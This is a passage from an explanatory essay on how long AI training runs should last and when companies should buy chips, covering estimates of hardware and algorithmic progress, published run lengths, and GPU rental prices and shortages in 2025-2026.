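One of the study's other tests is less convincing. NickGabs expected the longer runs in any given year to have used worse chips, because they had to start earlier. This pattern appeared only in 2016, which had just four runs. But the test could hardly have detected it, because at the hardware rate of 0.281 a year, a run that starts a month earlier gets chips only 2.3% worse, and the choice of chip type matters far more.

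The study also found that longer runs got much more computation per dollar, which suggests that developers could have gained by training for longer, but its method greatly exaggerates the difference. It counts the full price of the chips toward each run, even though companies use them for other work before and after. A one-week run therefore looks about fifty times as expensive per operation as a one-year run on the same machine.

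NickGabs also asked AI researchers how they decide. Many did not reply or said they could not say. People on the chat server of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said progress in hardware and software is too hard to predict for anyone to plan a run around it. They also said OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing chips partway through. This is second-hand, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

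NickGabs was more than 95% confident that the model does not describe how developers chose run lengths in the past, and 85% confident that this would stay true. The model's upper limits on run length can still hold, because a developer that wants to release its AI early, as well as get the most computation for its money, will choose a run shorter than the model's optimum. Short runs are therefore weak evidence for the model, since any reason to hurry would produce them.

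Fear of failure would also keep training runs short. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, a podcast interview, Sevilla recalls Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying that developers scale up gradually because they don't want to train a model for a very long time and then see the run go badly wrong.

The longest training run each year had tended to get longer. At the end of the study, NickGabs extended this noisy trend to 2030, which gave a ceiling of 4,758 hours, or about 6.6 months.

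### Chips arrive in jumps

The model also assumes that chips improve a little every day, but new generations come out every one to two years. Most runs last weeks or months, and a developer that delays one by a few weeks can usually buy only the same chips.

Suppose a new generation of chips comes out every 18 months and immediately doubles speed per dollar. If a developer plans a three-month run that must end on a fixed date, the chance that new chips will come out during the run is one in six.

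As with a fixed job, waiting for chips twice as fast helps only if they arrive in the first half of the planned run. This happens for one run in twelve, and the other eleven developers would lose computing time by waiting. For a nine-month run, waiting helps one time in four. A rival with newer chips is therefore a much greater threat to long runs than to short ones.

In its reply to the study, Epoch AI said that its argument still gives a convincing upper limit on the length of training runs. It agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against what they would lose by releasing late. But it expected a limit of about a year to roughly hold as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving as fast as they have recently.

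By then, Epoch AI also had better data showing that the training runs of notable models had become about 30% longer each year over the previous decade. If that continued, runs would grow from 90 days to nine months by 2030, and the limit would begin to matter.

### The estimates of 2025

In *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, Emberson and Edelman (2025) studied 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out. The length of training runs grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

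For the limit, they took hardware progress of 1.35× a year and algorithmic progress of 3× a year. The growth rates are the logarithms of these factors:

1 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 1 / (0.300 + 1.099) = 0.715 years = 8.6 months

A developer that mistook this for the best wait and delayed a three-month run by 8.6 months would train for 1.1 months and finish after 9.7 months in total.

The confidence interval for the limit runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Raising the hardware estimate from the bottom of its interval (1.25×) to the top (1.47×) shortens the limit only from 9.1 months to 8.1, while raising the algorithmic estimate from 2× to 6× shortens it from 12.1 months to 5.7.

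On these figures, the largest runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. A trend that reaches the limit in May 2027 implies runs of about four months in early 2025 and seven and a half months in December 2026. Emberson's list of run lengths, which Epoch AI has since extended to July 2025, shows that runs for some of the largest models were already shorter than the trend implies.

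| Model | Published | Training computation (FLOP) | Length (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |
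| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 |

GPT-4's training run was six times as long as GPT-3's. Grok 3 used 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 but trained for about as long. Some of the longest runs used much less computation. Falcon-180B trained for twice as long as Grok 3 with about a hundredth of the computation, probably because its developer had far fewer chips.

If the length of the largest runs grew by 1.4× a year from Grok 3's 90 days, it would reach 8.6 months in about April 2028. That is nearly a year after the central estimate but within the interval.

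Longer runs have been an easy way to get more computation, and according to Epoch AI they supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts that growth at about 5× a year for the models that use the most computation. If runs stopped lengthening by 1.4× a year, growth would fall to about 3.6× a year unless developers added chips faster, which they may be able to do. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3× a year.

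Anthropic recently delayed a large run, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, rather than to get better chips. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the decision to move the start of its next model's training from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

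The argument for waiting does not support delaying a three-month training run by six weeks. At the 2025 rates of improvement, the better chips and methods available after six weeks would shorten the run by about two weeks, so the model would still be finished about a month later than if the run had started immediately.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Few developers now publish enough to test the trend. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models whose parameters anyone can download. Only two met the requirement for reporting how long development took. Some others gave the total hours their chips ran, but too little detail about the method or the stage of training.

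Readers can calculate a run's length from its total chip hours only if the developer also says how many chips it used at each point. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a much smaller language model, gives unusually complete figures. The main stage of training took about 235,000 chip hours on up to 512 chips. It would have lasted 19 days if all 512 had run throughout, but it lasted about 23 because the developers did not use all of them from the start.

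They then spent seven days on a middle stage and 20 hours teaching the model to handle long texts. The middle stage took nearly a quarter of the calendar time but less than 5% of the computing, because it ran on only 64 chips. It could have finished in about a day on all 512 chips. The developers could therefore have shortened the run, and its length had nothing to do with waiting for better chips.

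The length of even a well-documented run can be uncertain. Epoch AI's list gives 89 days for Llama 3.1 405B, while its study of data movement gives around two months. There is little public evidence of how long training runs have lasted for the largest models since Grok 3. Run lengths may have kept growing by 1.4× a year, or developers may have kept their runs at about three months and bought more chips.

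### When several runs share one model

Developers also now train models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large amount of text. In post-training, it practises tasks and gets feedback. Developers can repeat post-training on the same pretrained model, known as the base model, and release a better version each time.

According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on doing more post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 still did better on many tests.

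Suppose a developer pretrains a base model for three months, post-trains it for one month and releases it. Eight months later, it post-trains the same base model for another month and releases the result. The training run for the second release could be counted as one month of new computing, five months of total computing or 13 months from start to finish, and only the last of these exceeds 8.6 months.

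But the limit applies to work that a developer can no longer change, so the 13-month figure is the wrong one to compare with it. Each round of post-training can use new chips and the latest methods, and only the base model still depends on the old ones. At the 2025 rates, a developer could pretrain an equally good base model a year later for about a quarter of the cost. In practice, the developer therefore has to decide when to replace the base model.

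Good post-training methods can postpone that date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists estimates that a single post-training improvement usually helps a model as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 30. A developer that can add such an improvement to an old base model has less reason to train a new one.

### How fast training methods improve

Ho's survey also shows how uncertain the 3× figure for algorithmic progress is. The estimates in the pretraining studies he found, including their error margins, range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. His own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

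Some researchers pick a level of performance and plot how much computation the most efficient model needed to reach it at each date. Because there are so few models, the estimates can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from these two models would imply that efficiency improves fivefold every month, or about 240-million-fold a year.

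*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once, placing them on a single scale of capability even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Among systems with the same training recipe, capability rises by 0.168 points for every e-fold increase in computation. Better methods added 0.297 points a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives a growth rate of 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. For the most capable systems alone, the estimate rises to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

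Ho points out that statistical models of this kind can mislead if they assume that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. One critic estimates that the true rate could be up to nine times lower than one of Ho's own papers found. The differences between developers can be large. In September 2026 the AI company Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less computation, according to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). At 3× a year, that gap between two companies in the same year equals more than three and a half years of progress.

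The highest estimates come from studying newer models that match the capabilities of earlier ones. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI risk research institute MIRI, finds that the computation needed to reach an existing level of capability fell by 16× to 60× a year between 2023 and 2025. Experiments that hold more things constant give much lower figures. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay the same, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds about 2.1×. Amodei's guess, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is about 4×.

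The table shows the limit that each figure would give, with hardware improving by 1.35× a year.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Limit (months) |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | 1.6× | 15.6 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1× | 11.5 |
| Emberson and Edelman | 3× | 8.6 |
| Amodei's guess | 4× | 7.1 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6× | 5.7 |
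| Ho's best guess | 10× | 4.6 |
| MIRI, low end | 16× | 3.9 |
| MIRI, high end | 60× | 2.7 |

At the bottom of the table, even a three-month run is too long. But the catch-up figures do not apply to a leading developer. A company that is behind can reach a stronger model's level cheaply by training on its outputs (distillation). The leader has no stronger model to copy, and waiting will not give it one unless somebody else trains it. The limit on run length is therefore shorter for followers than for leaders.

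#### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the measured progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. He admits that his evidence is not very detailed, but Ho finds the argument persuasive because developers now filter their text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data.

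The limit depends on whether a developer can use an improvement in a run that has already started. Developers can often feed better text into a half-trained model but can rarely change its basic design. If most progress comes from data, they have less reason to wait than the 8.6-month figure suggests. At the 2025 rates, a developer that could adopt every new method immediately but could not change its chips would do best with a run of about 17 months.

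#### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. According to Ho's summary, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Because the Transformer's advantage was greater in the larger runs, part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may come from using a few old ideas at a larger scale.

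The study estimates a total efficiency gain of 3,360×, including a factor of 1,309 from changes that depend on scale. Dividing the first by the second leaves a gain of about 2.6× over roughly eleven years, or 9% a year. A developer that already has the Transformer, and whose budget will not grow, might gain little more than this by waiting for better algorithms. The limit would then be 2.6 years instead of 8.6 months.

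This is an extreme case. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the study extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times as large. They also leave out post-training and do not measure the gains from better data. Ho notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain by scale alone. A rate of several times a year still seems more likely than 9%. At that rate, the limit is between about four months and a year.

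### If AI speeds up its own development

The limit would shrink if AI systems took over much of the research. If the continuous rate of algorithmic progress doubled, raising yearly improvement from 3× to 9×, the limit would fall from 8.6 months to 4.8. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a much faster case, in which AI does all the research and algorithms become twice as efficient every month. The continuous growth rate for algorithms alone is then 8.3 a year, which gives a limit of about six weeks.

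Forethought, a research organisation, asks whether training would hold back such rapid progress. If each new model needed a three-month run, discoveries could come faster than developers could use them. Forethought argues that developers would shorten their runs. When a better algorithm halves the computation a model needs, they can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time.

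In its central case, algorithms have to double in efficiency five times before AI research goes twice as fast. Developers would use a sixth doubling to halve the length of their runs. Progress would still accelerate, but each step would take about 20% longer. The waiting argument gives nearly the same result, because if research goes twice as fast, the growth rate doubles and the best run length roughly halves.

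Developers might not shorten their training runs before AI takes over the research. In Forethought's simulations, if runs still took 100 days at that point, the acceleration would take about three times as long as it would if improvements needed no retraining. With 30-day runs, it would take about twice as long.

Some evidence suggests that progress is already speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, but attributes it to models that reason before they answer rather than to AI doing the research. Having AI do the research would also help less if most improvements depend on scale, because progress would require larger training runs as well as better ideas.

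Chips must do some training steps in sequence, which also limits how short a run can be. Forethought's simulations start from a model trained with 10^29 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate of this limit, called the latency wall, implies that a run of that size takes at least about a week. At that limit, if a better algorithm halves the computation by shrinking the model and its data together, the shortest possible run becomes only 29% shorter. Training would then fall behind the research, however many chips the developer had.

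## Why AI companies buy chips now

AI companies buy current chips even though they know better ones are coming. Large numbers of Nvidia's next-generation chips will arrive in 2027. Yet in June 2026 the bank JPMorgan estimated that chipmakers would ship 16.3 million AI chips that year, up from 10.1 million in 2025, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), an issue of a technology newsletter.

The formulas so far leave out the cost of waiting to buy. A company that could rent out its chips, or sell the work of the models that run on them, loses a month's income for every month it waits.

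### The buyer's rule

Let P be today's price for a certain amount of computing speed, y the yearly income from it after running costs, and r the interest rate. If a company delays the purchase a little, the price falls by g × P × delay and the company saves r × P × delay in interest. It loses y × delay in income. It should therefore buy now if:

y > (g + r) × P

Suppose a chip costs $30,000, g is 0.30 and interest is 8%. Waiting saves money at a rate of $9,000 a year from the falling price and $2,400 a year in interest, so the chip has to earn $11,400 a year after running costs to justify buying it now. That is about $1.30 an hour if the chip runs all the time, or $1.86 if it runs 70% of the time.

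Equivalently, the company should buy if the chip's payback time, P / y years, is shorter than 1 / (g + r), which is 2.6 years here. Without interest, a chip bought after a wait of s years has paid for itself by s + (P / y) × e^(−gs). This is the astronomers' formula for the finishing time, with the payback time in place of N. So 1/g is again the best length for the period after the wait, which here is the payback period, and not for the wait itself.

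Suppose the chip would earn only $9,000 a year. The company should wait until the price falls to $9,000 / 0.38, or about $23,700, which takes nine and a half months. Waiting 1/g, or 3.3 years, would leave it worse off than buying today.

The rule determines only when to buy a chip. A chip that earns a lot this year may still be a bad purchase if its income then collapses, because its total income must also cover its price.

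### What a chip costs and earns

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The research company SemiAnalysis, in *The Great GPU Shortage*, equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That works out to roughly $79,000 up front per chip, including its share of the building and network, and $1,900 a year to run.

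With g at 0.30 and interest at 8%, such a chip has to rent for about $3.64 an hour if it is always busy, or $5.21 if it is busy 70% of the time. At the faster rate of improvement that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the threshold for a chip busy 70% of the time rises to about $6.50. These thresholds are somewhat too high, because the building doesn't lose value as fast as the chips.

Actual rents were well above them in late 2026. SpaceX, which rents out part of its computing capacity, had cut its prices by 20% to 35% but was still asking $10 to $12 an hour for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. At $10 an hour and 70% use, the owner would recover the $79,000 in 16 months.

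Large, long contracts pay the owner much less. SemiAnalysis finds that cloud companies that rent chips to AI developers for four or five years mostly expect a yearly return in the teens. If the chips are worthless after five years, that return works out to a net income of 28% to 33% of the chips' price each year. The rule requires 38%, so these companies should apparently wait.

But the rule assumes a company that buys chips later will earn the same rent in later years as one that bought earlier. A five-year contract fixes today's rent for the whole period, and a company that waited might have to sign at a lower rent. The AI developer renting the chips takes on the risk that rents will fall.

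The choice between buying and waiting was also closer a year earlier. In October 2025, Nvidia's older H100 rented for $1.70 an hour on one-year contracts. At 70% use, it would earn $10,400 a year before running costs, too little to justify buying the illustrative $30,000 chip. A buyer who used the rule then would have waited for prices to fall, but rents rose.

### The price rises of 2026

According to SemiAnalysis, most of the market expected H100 rents to fall sharply as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived, but demand for AI grew faster than the supply of either chip. By March 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, and some renters were subletting parts of their clusters.

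Memory made the shortage worse. Contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result.

The table shows three measures of rent per chip-hour. The index comes from Ornn, a company that tracks completed rentals. Its spring figure for the B200, a Blackwell chip, is from Tunguz (2026), and the November figure is from SpaceX资讯's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026). The posted prices are medians from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), and the mix of chips on offer changes from month to month.

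| Chips and measure | Earlier rent | Later rent |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (Oct 2025) | $2.35 (Mar 2026) |
| B200, Ornn's index | $2.31 (Mar 2026) | $9.07 (Nov 2026) |
| Chips from 2024 or later, posted price | $2.12 (Oct 2024) | $5.45 (Nov 2026) |
| Chips from 2020 to 2023, posted price | $1.35 (Oct 2024) | $1.60 (Nov 2026) |
| Older chips, posted price | $1.77 (Oct 2024) | $1.06 (Nov 2026) |

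Only the oldest group behaved as the waiting argument assumes, with rents falling at a continuous rate of about 0.25 a year.

H100 rental prices vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s offered in July for $1.38 to $12.29 an hour. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Either of these October prices would be high enough to justify buying the illustrative chip.

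#### Has price-performance kept improving?

Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance buyers get per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. The improvement may have been slower than that average in 2026, when servers became more expensive. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips, now makes up 63% of the cost of their components, up from 52% in early 2024, so a memory shortage raises the cost of new chips more than it did then.

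A team that waited from early March to late November 2026 to rent B200s got about a quarter as much computing for its money as it would have in March. Newer chips were still better value than older ones on any given day. In late November, a B200 cost about 1.4 times as much to rent as an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, but its peak 16-bit speed is about 2.3 times as high.

Operation counts may also understate the improvement for companies that mainly run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

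### What companies gain by starting early

#### Rivals and revenue

Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's has grown threefold a year. If either company had spent nothing for a year, it could have bought 49% more computing per dollar afterward, but its rival's spending would have grown three- or fourfold.

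Both companies also need chips to serve their customers, so these figures don't prove that either buys chips because the other does. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later. A company without enough chips to run its models cannot meet such demand, and might struggle to win the customers back later.

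Early revenue also makes it easier to raise money for the next purchase. And by selling a model, a developer learns what customers will pay for, which it would not learn just by having a larger budget next year.

Waiting could even leave a company with no chips to buy. For most of 2026, AI developers and the largest cloud companies reserved nearly all new capacity under contracts of about five years, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Smaller labs that wanted chips for less than three years found almost none.

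#### Chips that outlast the training run

The late team in the twenty-year example buys a machine for one job, but an AI company can use its chips for other work when a run ends. A three-month run takes up 5% of the life of a chip that lasts five years, so the company doesn't need to recover the chip's full price from that run.

Chips can still have value when their owner's plan for them fails. SpaceX struggled to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites because of network delays and mismatched chips, so it rented the data centre to Anthropic instead, as Constantin reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). However, SpaceX was lucky to need a tenant during a shortage.

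Older chips can also stay in use when the rental market favors renters. SemiAnalysis writes that H100s can still offer the best value for some training jobs. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, keep old chips useful because customers can run the models cheaply on rented hardware. Ornn estimates the cost at $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens of output if the chips are always busy. Few are, so the real cost would usually be higher.

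#### Construction takes years

A company that wants a very large computer has to start long before it can use it. Epoch AI estimates how long the main steps take:

- buying tens of thousands of chips: about half a year
- building a data centre: one to two years
- building a very large data centre or power plant: two to three years
- building an advanced chip factory: four to five years

A company that waited two years for better chips and only then spent two years building a data centre would have no computer for four years. It does better to start on the land, building and power connection now, because these don't get much cheaper, and to choose the chips as late as its suppliers allow. This is the same plan as collecting training data first and buying the machine afterwards.

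Some projects go much faster. xAI finished the first stage of its Colossus supercomputer in 122 days. Epoch AI's best guess is still that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year, though it considers four months plausible.

### Reasons to hold back

Waiting to buy a chip can be worthwhile even if the chip would earn enough on average, when its earnings are uncertain. Suppose the $30,000 chip is equally likely to earn $22,000 or $2,000 a year, and the company will learn which in a year. The average is $12,000 a year, which passes the test. Buying now gives an average profit of $30,000 over the next five years, ignoring interest. If the company waits a year, the price will have fallen to $22,200. Buying then, and only if the chip will earn the higher amount, gives an average profit of almost $33,000 over the same five years.

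Epoch AI expects investors to deal with this by spending in steps. They might increase their spending tenfold, release products, see what those earn and then decide whether to increase it again. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

A company that buys chips in steps is also waiting, since it buys some of them later. But each step is now very large. The venture capital firm a16z, in *a16z State of Markets II* (2026), puts the capital spending of five big technology companies at $777 billion for 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that spending by a similar group would exceed their cash flow from operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to borrow or draw on savings, so a mistaken forecast costs them more.

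#### How fast chips lose value

Many companies spread the cost of a chip evenly over six years in their accounts, so after three years they still value it at half its purchase price. By then, the same speed costs 41% of that price if g is 0.30, or 30% at Epoch AI's measured rate.

In 2026, chips seemed to be holding their value better than companies' accounts assumed. Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from a16z, compared chip rents with a line falling evenly over six years and found that October rents were 9% to 143% above it, depending on the chip. But rents for the H100 and the older A100 had been below the line for more of their history than above it. High rents during one year of scarcity are weak evidence of what a chip will earn in its fifth year.

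Rents began to fall soon after. By late November, Ornn's index for the B300, another Blackwell chip, was down 24% from its October peak, and its index for the H200 was down 16% from its November peak. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. SemiAnalysis recorded a 10% fall in contract prices for the newest Blackwell chips, the first monthly fall for those chips.

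华尔街见闻 attributes the fall in rents mainly to new supply, not weaker demand. SpaceX is building three gigawatts of capacity, and American export rules have forced the owners of another 300 megawatts to look for new tenants. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that only clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips with slower networks were getting cheaper, while rents for large, well-connected clusters were still rising. He stands to gain from high rents, but the distinction matters for training, which needs large clusters.

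#### Buying just before a new generation

The earlier test for waiting for a new chip generation compared only finishing dates. With income and interest included, waiting a time w for chips with k times the speed per dollar pays when:

w < P × (1 − 1/k) / (y − rP)

For a $79,000 GB300 at $10 an hour and 70% use, waiting for a new generation that doubles speed per dollar is worthwhile only if it is less than about nine months away. A company should buy now if the new chips are a year away, and wait if they are six months away and it can get them when they come out.

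Delivery times make this harder. If an order takes six months to arrive and the new generation is due in twelve, the company will have only six months to earn back what it paid for the old chips before the same speed costs half as much. That time starts when the chips begin running, so a sensible purchase can become a bad one if a large order arrives late or before the building has power.

快科技's *英伟达GPU现需求下滑信号，马斯克公开求购* (2026) describes many GB300s as idle, including racks that Amazon bought for $5 billion the year before. With g at 0.30 and interest at 8%, leaving $5 billion of chips idle costs their owner $1.9 billion a year. The article doesn't explain why the chips are idle.

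### If every buyer waited

A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that waiting for better chips works only while other customers keep paying to develop them. It is harder to say how much progress would slow if everyone waited.

Many products get cheaper as factories make more of them. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that each doubling of total production cut the labour needed for an aeroplane by about a fifth. If chip prices followed the same curve and total production doubled every year, g would be 0.22. If production stopped, g would be zero, and nobody would gain by waiting.

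The effect of production on costs is hard to separate from the effect of time in the historical data. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested both explanations on 62 technologies and found that they predicted costs almost equally well, because production had usually grown exponentially over time. Lower prices also increase sales, so part of the link between price and production comes from price affecting production.

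Research costs are a more direct reason to think that chip progress depends on sales, because somebody has to pay the researchers. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Nvidia's spending on research and development rose from $7.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later.

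Over the same two years, however, Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion to $130 billion. Its research spending grew far more slowly, so it would not have to shrink in proportion if sales fell. Chips due in the next year or two are already designed, so a pause in buying would slow progress mostly after that. A shortage of new factories would take even longer to appear.

A general pause in buying would also tend to end itself. Once buyers saw that prices had stopped falling, g would drop to zero, and the $30,000 chip would need to earn only $2,400 a year, instead of $11,400, to be worth buying at once. Many companies would then start buying again. At first, though, prices would probably fall faster as chipmakers cleared their unsold stock, and buyers would take this as a reason to wait longer.

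In 2026 the rush for chips made memory scarce and raised the price of renting computers. Customers paid more for computing, though their spending also helped fund cheaper computing later. If the industry had bought a little more slowly, it might have paid less for the same chips without much harm to research.

A fall in spending on AI chips may soon provide a partial test. 快科技 reports that SemiAnalysis expects world spending on them to fall by 28% in 2028, to $758 billion. Chipmakers would still have a huge sum to draw on, but they would be planning new factories for a market that had just shrunk.
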